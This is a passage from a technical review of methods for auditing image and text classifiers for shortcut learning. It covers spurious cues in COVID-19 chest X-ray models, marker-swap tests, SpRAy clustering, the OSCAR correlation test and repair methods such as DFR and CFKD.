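A network can do almost perfectly on either dataset without learning anything about lungs. In the pooled dataset, a rule that calls every GitHub-COVID image positive and every NIH image negative gets all 312 positives right and only 96 of the 112,216 negatives wrong, for an AUC of 0.9996. The equivalent rule is perfect on the Valencia dataset. For comparison, the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 in the pneumonia data that Zech and colleagues studied. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as cropping or lettering style, therefore predicts the label about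 as well as the disease does. Statistical adjustment can't fix this, because it needs positives and negatives from the same source.

The AUC of the networks trained on the pooled dataset fell from 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset to 0.76 on the Valencia images. For the networks trained on the Valencia images, it fell from 0.995 on Valencia images to 0.70 on the pooled images. Since chance is 0.5, the first group lost 47% of its advantage over guessing and the second lost 60%. This is roughly what DeGrave and colleagues mean when they report that half the predictive performance disappeared.

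### Other explanations for the drop

A drop at a new hospital isn't yet evidence of a shortcut, and the team tested three other explanations.

Flexible models can be more prone to learning accidental patterns, so the researchers also trained two simpler models: AlexNet, an older design, and a logistic regression on 1,024 fixed image features. The original networks predicted 14 other findings alongside COVID-19. In case this labelling scheme was at fault, the team retrained them to predict COVID-19 alone. None of these variants had an AUC above 0.74 on outside data.

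The remaining possibility was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Journal figures tend to show visible disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some patients who tested positive may have had clear lungs. When the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19, the outside AUC of the Valencia-trained networks rose from 0.70 to 0.74, which is within the variation between training runs.

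DeGrave and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations are the best remaining explanation. This is reasonable, but an argument by elimination depends on having a complete list of explanations. For instance, a network could learn real signs of pneumonia in a form that only works at one scanner's contrast settings, and it would fail elsewhere too. The drop also doesn't show which cue is responsible.

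### Maps and generated images

The team looked for candidate cues with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines instead of using one. The baselines were COVID-negative X-rays from the training data, so each map explains how an image's output differs from that of a typical negative. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. These markers differed in style between the sources. Other maps highlighted arrows left over from journal figures, the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

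Given the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, white letters on a dark background might attract high scores whether or not the network uses them. DeGrave and colleagues checked the maps only in general. In 100 X-rays that the network had classified as negative, they replaced the top-scoring 10% of pixels with the matching pixels from an average COVID-positive image. This changed the output significantly more than replacing a random 10%. But the comparison probably makes the maps look better than they are, because the method, like Integrated Gradients, favours pixels whose values are far from the baseline, and replacing those alters the image more.

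The researchers also trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to convert negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. In a GAN, one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. These GANs also had to recover the original image when converting it back, which discourages needless changes. Their training did not involve the COVID-19 classifiers, so their changes are evidence about the data, not about any classifier. The GANs made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the borders.

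The classifiers then assigned the converted images to the opposite class. Their AUC, measured against the original labels, fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.11 for the other. So the GANs had changed most of what the classifiers used. But they changed the lungs, letters and borders at once, and this test can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Swapping the markers

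To isolate the markers, the researchers took one positive and one negative X-ray and exchanged only the laterality markers. As a control, they exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size between the same two images. Pasting in a patch can disturb a network by itself, for example by creating an edge, and the random patches show how large that disturbance is. If $r$ of the $n$ random patches have a larger effect than the marker in the same direction, the p-value is

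$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}.$$

They ran a similar test on the shoulders, which tended to touch the top border in positive images and sit slightly lower in negative ones. They copied the shoulder region of a negative X-ray into its top corners, compared the effect with that of random patches, and repeated the test on another X-ray.

The outputs are log odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19, so an output of 0 corresponds to 50%. The table shows the outputs converted to probabilities, along with the number of random patches that had a larger effect, calculated from the published p-values.

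| Edit | Log odds before and after | Probability before and after | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray given the negative's marker | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray given the positive's marker | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 50% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative X-ray | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up in another negative X-ray | −8.75 → −3.33 | 0.02% → 3.5% | 6 of 1,000 |

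Changing a marker of a few letters on the negative X-ray raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. For that image, this is as close to proof as an auditor is likely to get, because only the marker changed and almost no other patch of its size had such an effect. The positive X-ray stayed firmly positive with the wrong marker, so the network must have had other evidence, from the lungs or from further shortcuts. Neither shoulder edit changed the diagnosis.

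As another control, DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers that the maps had *not* highlighted. The log odds moved by less than 0.1, no more than random patches would explain (p = 0.25 and 0.90). Those markers were also lettering on an X-ray, so maps that simply reflected salience should have highlighted them too. In these few images, the attributions distinguished markers that affected the predictions from those that didn't.

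The swap tests are limited by their small size. Each row of the table describes a single X-ray, and the 1,000 in the last column is the number of patches, not patients. A p-value of 0.005 is strong evidence that the marker mattered in that image, but it doesn't show how often markers matter across the dataset. To find that out, an auditor would repeat the swap on a large random sample and report the distribution of changes. Exchanging markers between two positives from the same source would also help, by showing how much the network reacts to any new marker, regardless of style.

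### Shortcuts that work at the new hospital too

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body about as well at new hospitals as at the old ones. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore keep using either cue at a new hospital.

A cue can inflate the external score only if it correlates with the disease in the same direction in both datasets, and the paper's counts are mixed on this. Women made up 35.8% of the GitHub-COVID images against 43.5% of the NIH images, and 43.2% of the Valencia positives against 50.9% of the negatives. The direction is the same, but guessing from sex alone would give an AUC of only about 0.54 in either dataset. The beam's direction is a much stronger cue in Valencia, where 58% of the positives were front-to-back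 images, which are common for patients too ill to stand, against 5% of the negatives. In the pooled dataset the relationship is reversed (26% of GitHub-COVID images against 40% of NIH images), so a network that had learned it there would have done worse in Valencia. Shoulder position is a better example, because the edits showed that the network used it and DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in both datasets.

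From this they conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That may well be true, but they didn't measure the share. Their estimate assumes that shortcuts caused the whole drop in performance on external data and that transferable cues account for a good part of the remaining performance.

Chest drains provide a clearer case of a shortcut that transfers. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so its presence on an X-ray usually means that someone has already made the diagnosis. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. With 24,000 training images, the AUC on Stanford images was 0.85 when all the positive patients had drains and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images the figures were 0.81 and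 0.66. Someone who tested the network at the NIH on a half-and-half mixture would have seen 0.74 and might have thought it tolerable, although it did far worse on the undiagnosed patients for whom it would be most useful. (Patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse, so comparing subgroups is weaker evidence than editing the drain out.)

DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. Adding more hospitals may not be enough on its own. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection* (2024), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues trained ten published designs on X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The models performed adequately on British patients but poorly on patients from Spain.

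### Testing the dataset without attributions

An auditor who already suspects a particular cue can look for it before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, did this for contrast and sharpness, which vary with the scanner and its software. A map can't highlight such cues because they have no location, like the sepia tone that LIME can't explain.

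They took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings, split them at random into two groups, and altered the contrast or the sharpness of one group. A network trained to tell the groups apart can learn only the alteration, since there is no disease to see. Zhang and colleagues call the result a shortcut detective, and it has to pass two exams:

- On COVID-19 data without the shortcut, it should be unable to tell positives from negatives. The researchers used X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where both groups came from the same hospitals in the same months. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56.
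- When the researchers planted the shortcut in the same data, the detective should find it. It separated the groups perfectly.

The test on clean data matters because COVID-19 itself makes parts of the lungs look whiter. If that were enough to trigger the contrast detector, its AUC on that data would have been well away from 0.5.

On COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, the detectives had AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three collections curated by medical professionals, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these collections contained both positives and negatives from the Valencia region, which fits the advice to collect both from the same places. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the three clinical collections. One trained on the Henry Ford images scored 0.78 on its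 own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on other collections.

Zhang and colleagues treat any AUC that differs significantly from 0.5 as a sign of a shortcut, yet several of the supposedly clean results also differ significantly, if only slightly. The first exam also rests on the assumption that the Henry Ford data are clean. And a detective finds only the cue it was trained on, so it would have missed the laterality markers, which DeGrave and colleagues found because the maps highlighted them. The detective tests whether the data contain a named shortcut and the edit tests whether a given classifier uses it, so the two approaches complement each other.

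### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits have edited thousands of X-rays, where earlier ones edited a handful. The simplest edit is to cover the part of the image that ought to matter. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) used 93,203 PadChest images and five diagnoses. For every diagnosis, networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images showing only the lungs. Networks trained without the lungs, and even without the rectangle around them, still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.60, so the pixels outside the lungs held more information about pneumonia than those three facts.

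Some of that may not be a shortcut. The heart lies outside the lung mask, so a network should be able to recognise an enlarged heart without seeing the lungs, and fluid around the lungs can show at their edges. Pneumonia is harder to explain this way. The mask can also leak information because its outline preserves the shape of the lungs, so the researchers also tried rectangles.

Image generators now allow more specific edits. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray. Radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. In every publicly available model the researchers tested, adding a single disease raised predictions for unrelated ones. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised all of the Ark+ model's other predictions by 20 to 58 percentile points.

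The edit itself needs checking here. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of images to which the tool was meant to add a different finding (and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs), so a higher prediction for an enlarged heart was often correct. A higher prediction for a hernia is better evidence of a shortcut. The generator may also leave traces that affect predictions. When Zhang and colleagues ran their contrast detective on X-rays from RoentGen, the generator inside RoentMod, it distinguished them from real X-rays almost perfectly. Cooke and colleagues report no major change in the distribution of pixel brightness after their edits, but an unedited X-ray passed through the same generator would be a safer control than the original.

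In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of control, a model trained without the shortcut. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, with an increasingly strong artificial link between the fluid and the X-ray view. They then changed only the view in each test image. This edit flipped 11% of predictions when there was no link in training and 47% when the link was strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, too narrow a range to reveal the problem. An auditor who tested only one model could easily mistake an 11% flip rate for a small shortcut, when it may only reflect imperfect edits and borderline cases.

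Edits of this kind have become more important as evidence of the limits of using maps alone has accumulated. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a map that concentrates on the chest indicates a correct prediction. They divided the share of the attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers, so a map with 80% of its attribution in a region covering half the image would score 1.6. They measured how well this score separated correct from incorrect positive findings. For their convolutional network, the AUC was 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 at two hospitals in Hanoi. The model's confidence separated them better, with AUCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69 respectively.

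Adding the map score to measures of confidence barely helped a detector fitted at the NIH. It could not have improved the AUC by more than 0.011 at any site, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the NIH, errors were slightly more common when maps concentrated on the chest, but in Hanoi the relationship was reversed. One likely reason is that a map can highlight the chest even when the model is relying on the wrong feature there, such as a chest drain.

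## How are thousands of attributions turned into a finding about a dataset?

A single map can suggest a hypothesis about a dataset but isn't enough to judge it, because the auditor chooses which maps to open and which to remember. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the watermark, so someone who opened ten at random would miss it 11% of the time. If a cue appears in 1% of the pictures, 50 random maps will miss it 60% of the time. Opening more maps raises the opposite risk of seeing a problem that isn't there. Maps tend to highlight whatever stands out, so a few hundred will nearly always include some strange ones, which make more appealing figures than the ordinary ones.

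What a person finds in a set of attribution maps depends on how observant they are and how well they know the subject, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) calls investigator bias. Methods that measure a network's sensitivity to a named concept across a whole dataset don't help with the search, because someone has to name the concept first.

An alternative to examining attribution maps is to look for outliers in the network's internal activations. Anders and colleagues tried this on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one, they put a tiny grey patch on 25% of the airplanes. In the other, they put it on 10% of all the pictures and relabelled those as airplanes, which is how an attacker plants a backdoor. A standard outlier score identified the relabelled pictures perfectly (AUC 1.0) but did barely better than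 chance on the airplanes with patches. A frog labelled "airplane" has nothing in common with the other airplanes except the patch, whereas an airplane with a patch still looks like an airplane. This kind of outlier search therefore misses ordinary shortcuts. The comparison didn't include attributions, so it doesn't show whether they would have found this one.

### Clustering the maps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the horse study, sorts the maps into groups so that a person has to look at only a few examples of each. It works on one class at a time:

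1. Compute an attribution map, usually with LRP, for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the maps. This saves time, and two maps that highlight the same corner a few pixels apart then look alike.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which each map is a point with links to its nearest neighbours. A common choice for the strength of the link between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is $s_{ij} = \exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, two maps at distance 1 have a link of 0.61, and two at distance 3 have a link of 0.01.
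4. Replace each map with a few numbers that describe its place in the graph.
5. Run a standard clustering algorithm on those numbers and plot them in two dimensions.
6. Look at the images and maps in each cluster, and decide whether the network has a good reason for its predictions there.

The fourth step is the "spectral" one. Let $S$ be the table of link strengths and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row totals. The method computes $L = I - D^{-1}S$ and takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Suppose there are only four maps, and the only links are between maps 1 and 2 and between maps 3 and 4, each with strength 1. Then $L$ has the eigenvalue 0 twice, with eigenvectors $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Each map's entries in these two eigenvectors become its coordinates, so maps 1 and 2 are both placed at $(1,0)$ and maps 3 and 4 at $(0,1)$, where any clustering algorithm will separate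 them. Real graphs rarely divide this cleanly, but two loosely connected groups still give two eigenvalues near zero and then a jump, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to judge how many clusters there were.

A cluster means only that the network's evidence fell in similar places for those images. Images of horses that all face left might form a cluster too. The sixth step, which still depends on a person, therefore determines whether a cluster leads to a finding about the dataset.

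Anders and colleagues tested the procedure on handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, each on a dataset in which 20% of the examples of one digit had a distinctive colour, and then coloured every test image to see which networks relied on it. The clusters separated well, which signals a problem, for six of the ten digits. For five of those six, the warning was correct, as accuracy on the coloured images was below 30%. The sixth, the digit 1, looked like a false alarm, since the colour reduced its network's accuracy much less. The network for the digit 8 often classified coloured images as 8s, yet its clusters showed no sign of a problem. The procedure therefore produced one miss and one doubtful alarm in ten cases, even though the flaw was very simple.

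### What the clusters showed in ImageNet

Reading eigenvalues by hand is feasible for the 20 classes of the horse benchmark but hardly for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders and colleagues therefore scored each class by how well its clusters separate. For each of several clusterings, they compared the spread between the cluster centres with the spread inside the clusters, then averaged the results to get the score, $\tau$. A high $\tau$ means that the network treats some images in the class very differently from the rest.

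To test the score, the researchers inspected the 20 classes with the highest values, the 20 with the lowest and 63 picked at random, judging by eye whether each contained a suspicious cue. Among the top 20, the score ranked the suspicious classes well above the others. In the other two sets, its ranking was close to chance, and some of the lowest-scoring classes also had suspicious cues. A very high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but a middling or low score is little evidence either way. The test also relied on the researchers' own opinion of what belongs in each class.

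The clusters turned up a varied list of candidates:

- **Garbage truck:** a watermark in the bottom left corner.
- **Carton:** Chinese characters across the middle of the picture, and an Alibaba watermark that also appears in many other classes.
- **Stole:** the heads of the mannequins wearing the stoles.
- **Mountain bike:** a grey border with a watermark.
- **Laptop:** one computer-generated laptop, always at the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on its lid.
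- **Swimming trunks:** bare male torsos.

The last of these was the hardest to find. It stood out only in attributions to one of the network's intermediate layers, not in the pixel maps. Even in that layer it was the third most distinct of 32 clusters, so an auditor who checked only the top cluster would have missed it. The two clusters ahead of it contained good pictures of swimming trunks.

Anders and colleagues then pasted several of the cues onto all the test pictures from 100 classes. The carton characters clearly lowered accuracy, and a jigsaw pattern made it collapse. The garbage truck watermark and the Alibaba mark made very little difference, even though the watermark had formed a neat cluster with high relevance. An auditor who relied on the clusters alone would have reported both marks.

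Even the jigsaw result needs care. After further training with the pattern pasted onto pictures of every class, accuracy on the altered pictures returned to about 50%, so the pattern hadn't simply covered up what the network needed. The original network might still have failed because the pictures looked unfamiliar. The better check is whether its wrong answers move to "jigsaw puzzle", in the way that the coloured digits drew predictions towards the colour's own class. (It is also debatable whether a jigsaw pattern is a spurious cue for jigsaw puzzles. For many of the pictures, as the researchers acknowledge, nothing else defines the class.)

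### Comparing the audited model with two others

The cats and dogs experiment suggested that a map is more informative when compared with the map of a network trained on balanced data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) turned that comparison into a statistical test, OSCAR. The auditor has to name a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, but doesn't need to know where it appears in the image.

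OSCAR needs three networks. For example, the audited model might predict blond hair after training on photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women. A baseline model predicts the same label but is trained on data in which hair colour and sex are roughly unrelated. An attribute model is trained on the same balanced data to predict sex.

For each network, the auditor makes attribution maps of the same test images, divides every map into the same regions, and ranks the regions within each image by their average attribution. The auditor then takes each region's median rank across all the images, which gives each network one number per region. Ranks make the three networks comparable, because their raw attributions aren't on a common scale.

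If the audited model looks for a person's sex, its list should resemble that of the attribute model. But any two networks that look at faces will agree to some extent, since both will ignore the background. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the baseline model's list can explain:

$$\rho_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{AB} - \rho_{AC}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AC}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}}.$$

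Here $A$ is the audited model, $B$ the attribute model and $C$ the baseline. Suppose $A$ and $B$ each have a correlation of 0.6 with $C$. If their correlation with each other is 0.36, the partial correlation is 0, because their resemblance to the baseline accounts for all of that 0.36. If their correlation with each other is 0.8, the partial correlation is $0.44/0.64 \approx 0.69$.

To get a p-value, OSCAR shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled lists agree as strongly as the real ones. It also resamples the test images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval.

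Achara and colleagues trained the audited hair model on 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men who weren't blond, 25 blond men, and 25 women who weren't blond. The partial correlation was about 0.96 for one network design and 0.85 for another. It was about 0.9 and 0.8 for chest X-rays with the same imbalance between sex and fluid around the lungs, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease on brain scans.

When the researchers weakened the bias they had deliberately introduced, by raising the number of exceptions from 25 to 2,000 in each of the two rare groups, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. This is better evidence than the high values from the deliberately biased models, which don't prove much. For the X-rays, the plain correlation between the audited and attribute models hardly moved, so the change was clear only after controlling for the baseline.

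They also compared OSCAR with a common alternative, testing whether sex can be predicted from the network's internal features. For one face model, a simple classifier predicted sex from these features with an AUC of 0.982 when the training data was most biased and 0.972 when it was balanced. The features contained information about sex in both cases, but this kind of test doesn't show whether the network used it.

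The p-values are less trustworthy than the correlations. Shuffling treats the regions as independent, but most of the maps came from Grad-CAM. For a standard ResNet-50 and images of this size, Grad-CAM computes a 7 × 7 grid and enlarges it. Neighbouring regions therefore largely repeat one another, so the p-values are probably too small.

A practical objection is that an auditor with enough balanced data to train the baseline and test all three networks can already measure accuracy in each group, which would expose the problem without any maps. The biased face model, for example, was right only 20.8% of the time on its worst group. OSCAR adds a map of where the audited and attribute models agree. The partial correlation is, up to a constant, a sum with one term for each region, and the map plots those terms. For the faces, it highlighted the lower part of the face instead of the hair.

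To test whether that location was right, Achara and colleagues turned down the highlighted regions inside the network and turned up the regions shared with the baseline. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the same weights to random positions, it averaged 21.1%. The second network design improved less, from 17.2% to 38.0%. On the X-rays, one design rose from 25.9% to 30.3% and the other fell from 34.6% to 33.4%. The map evidently located a real cue in the faces, which are all in roughly the same position in the frame. The results give much less reason to trust the map on the X-rays, where the cue seems to be spread over the image and the fluid isn't always in the same place.

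### Several shortcuts in one dataset

Taking the median over a test set hides any cue that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three networks but computes two partial correlations for each image. The shortcut alignment is the agreement between the audited and attribute models after removing what the baseline explains. The task alignment is the agreement between the audited model and the baseline after removing what the attribute model explains.

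Each of these has its own map of contributing regions. The method joins the two maps and finds recurring patterns across images using either K-means, which puts each image in exactly one group, or non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes each image as a mixture of patterns. The main experiments used NMF with eight patterns, a number that depends on how much an auditor wants to look at and doesn't estimate how many shortcuts exist.

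In one group of face pictures, nine of the ten most typical images were of men, eight were of blond people, and the network got nine wrong. Most of the ten showed blond men, whom the training data lacked. The method formed the group from the attribution maps, without using the labels.

To measure how useful the groups are, Achara and colleagues split each balanced test set in half. They learned the groups and their error rates on one half, then used them to rank the images in the other half by risk of error. Inspecting 20% of the images at random would find about 20% of the errors. The table gives the percentage of all errors that fall in the riskiest 20% of images, first for a vision transformer and then for a ResNet. The last two columns give the results of ranking the images by a single alignment number, without any groups.

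| Dataset and suspected cue | Shortcut groups | Low task alignment | High shortcut alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, sex | 63.5 / 59.3 | 64.8 / 63.5 | 36.5 / 35.0 |
| Fluid around the lungs, sex | 57.1 / 40.2 | 60.8 / 43.0 | 27.8 / 25.1 |
| Land or water bird, background | 48.1 / 73.8 | 46.2 / 79.5 | 29.8 / 36.7 |
| Tumour tissue, medical centre | 43.4 / 46.2 | 55.3 / 53.6 | 17.1 / 19.7 |
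| Melanoma, image source | 40.2 / 31.5 | 44.2 / 34.5 | 20.7 / 18.8 |

The groups beat random inspection in every case. But task alignment alone did better than they did in nine of the ten comparisons, so an auditor who only wants a list of likely errors doesn't need the groups. A richer version of the maps, which also keeps the regions where the models disagree, did better still in most cases but is harder to interpret.

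Shortcut alignment predicted errors poorly, and for the tissue and skin images it was no better than chance. On a balanced test set, a shortcut gives the right answer about half the time, so heavy reliance on it doesn't identify the mistakes. A network makes errors when it also fails to use the evidence that the baseline uses. None of these rankings used the audited model's own confidence. That would have been a natural comparison, because confidence did better than a map score in the study by Chapagai and colleagues.

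The masking tests are the weakest part of the evidence. Covering the regions that contributed most to task alignment usually hurt performance badly, as expected. Covering the shortcut regions should have narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, but with the group maps it did so for only three of the ten combinations of dataset and network. In one of those three, the ResNet for chest X-rays, it narrowed the gap by 5.9 percentage points, but covering random regions narrowed it by 5.7. In the tissue and skin images, the shortcut may be the stain or the camera's colour balance, which can't be removed by covering regions of the image.

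A region counts as supporting the shortcut if the audited and attribute models both rank it higher than the baseline would suggest, or if both rank it lower, so a bright patch on the map can mark a place that neither model relies on. When Achara and colleagues separated the two cases, recognisable features such as faces and backgrounds came mainly from the first. Regions from the second tended to be diffuse or to follow the borders of the image.

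Retraining the audited model also changes the list of images to inspect. Only 26% to 53% of the images in the riskiest fifth were the same for two independently trained sets of networks. The patterns were very stable when only the baseline or attribute model changed. This suggests that an auditor should report the pattern and its error rate, and treat the images as examples.

### From a wrong prediction back to the training text

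These image methods compare maps position by position, which works badly for text because the same telltale word can appear anywhere in a sentence. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2022) presents training-feature attribution, which retrieves the training examples that most influenced a given prediction, then scores the words in those examples by how much they contributed to that influence.

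Suppose a classifier labels a negative film review positive because it mentions "8/10" in passing. An ordinary attribution might highlight the "8/10" in that review. Training-feature attribution would also retrieve favourable training reviews and highlight similar ratings in them, showing the auditor where the classifier learned the association. If the same words recur across many predictions, the auditor has a candidate pattern to count in the full dataset.

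The method works best with a difficult validation set, on which the shortcut gives wrong answers. An auditor who doesn't yet suspect a shortcut may not have such a set. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also ran a small user study with language-processing researchers and describe the results as promising, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

### Repairs that depend on the groups

Many repair methods require knowing which training examples contain the cue, and SpRAy's clusters are one way to identify them. Delzer and Bender tested how well this works when the exceptions to a shortcut are rare. They used nine datasets made from five image tasks, four of which had two versions with different imbalances. Each dataset except the naturally biased one had 800 training images and 200 validation images. The rarest combination of class and cue had eight training images and two validation images.

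Almost none of the damage was visible in ordinary accuracy. In the simplest task, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness was the shortcut. The network scored 97.5% on the validation images, but on the test images its average group accuracy, which weights all four combinations of class and cue equally, was 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve.

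SpRAy didn't produce usable groups for four of the nine datasets. These were both versions of a hair colour task with sex as the cue, one version of a smile task with a watermark of varying boldness, and one version of a tumour task in which the cue was the colour cast of each hospital's slides. Delzer and Bender blame complex cues and severe imbalance. Sex, for example, shows in the hair, jaw, eyebrows and make-up, so maps of that cue don't separate cleanly into two groups.

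Rare groups are hard to detect partly because each map is linked to a fixed number of neighbours. Suppose that number is ten and only eight maps belong to the rare group. Even if those eight are nearly identical, each has only seven others to link to, so at least three of its links must go to maps outside the group. The group therefore doesn't form a separate piece of the graph that the eigenvectors could reveal. Using fewer neighbours would help, but an auditor would know to do this only if they already knew how rare the group was.

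Where SpRAy did work, it took a lot of tuning. Delzer and Bender tried different layers, numbers of eigenvectors and clustering algorithms, and sometimes marked out the clusters by hand. They also knew what the cue was, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups. Only a blinded user study could settle that.

They then compared five repairs, four of which need the groups:

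- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does worst.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue and flattens it, so that all images look the same in that respect.
- **RR-ClArC** uses the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
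- **Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD)** needs no groups. An image generator edits each picture until the network changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the right answer has really changed. If it hasn't, the edited picture joins the training set with its original label.

The table shows average group accuracy on the five datasets for which SpRAy's groups were usable. In cells with two figures, the first is for repair with the true groups and the second is for repair with SpRAy's groups.

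| Dataset | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiles, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tumours, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
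| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

(In the symmetric versions, 98% of one class has the cue and 98% of the other lacks it. In the asymmetric versions, one class is evenly split. The follicle images have a natural bias, because more mature follicles tend to be larger.)

With SpRAy's groups, RR-ClArC had the largest average gain, about 12 percentage points, but nearly all of it came from the squares, and it made the network worse on the follicles. P-ClArC gained about 11 points on average and improved the network on every dataset, so it looks like the safer choice when the groups are doubtful. Group DRO gained about 7 points and DFR about 2. DFR was at a disadvantage because its developers recommend retraining the last layer on fresh data, and here it had to reuse training images, in most cases only 32 of them.

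Some repairs did better with SpRAy's groups than with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute this to the validation set, which they used to choose the settings for each repair. The rarest group has only two images in that set, so a single changed prediction moves the group's accuracy by 50 points and the average across groups by 12.5. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little.

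CFKD gained about 21 points on average, far more than the others, though it did not help on the tumour images. It also had more help, from a teacher network that the researchers had trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert. A human expert would have to judge four edited versions of every image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. Marking the cue by hand in the original 1,000 images would take less work, but only an auditor who already knows what the cue is could do it.

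## Can attributions show that a dataset lacks the examples it needs?

The audits so far were searches for cues present in the data, such as a watermark or a style of lettering. But such a cue is misleading only because the data lack examples that contradict it. With enough watermarked pictures of other things, the watermark would not have helped the Fisher vector classifier identify horses. Missing examples are hard to find by inspecting the data, and an auditor who doesn't know the correct decision rule can't easily say what is missing.

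McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* by choosing the rule themselves. *PNAS* published a revised version in 2019 as *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*. They studied virtual screening, in which a model predicts which molecules will bind to a protein so that chemists can test the most promising ones. Nobody knows for certain which atoms are responsible for most real binding, so the researchers took real molecules from ZINC12, a public database of compounds, and labelled them using 16 invented rules for "binding". Each rule lists fragments (small groups of atoms) that must be present or absent, such as "naphthalene and no primary amine". Because the labels follow the rule without error, both the right answer and the right reason are known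 for every molecule.

They also balanced each dataset. For a rule about fragments A and B, equal numbers of molecules had both, only A, only B, and neither. Each combination had 1,200 molecules, so a rule with three fragments, which has eight combinations, had 9,600. They held out about 10% of the molecules for testing. For example, the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl" requires a nitrogen with two hydrogens, an oxygen between two carbons, and a six-carbon ring. A network can't do well by checking for only two of these fragments, because 1,200 molecules have those two and lack the third.

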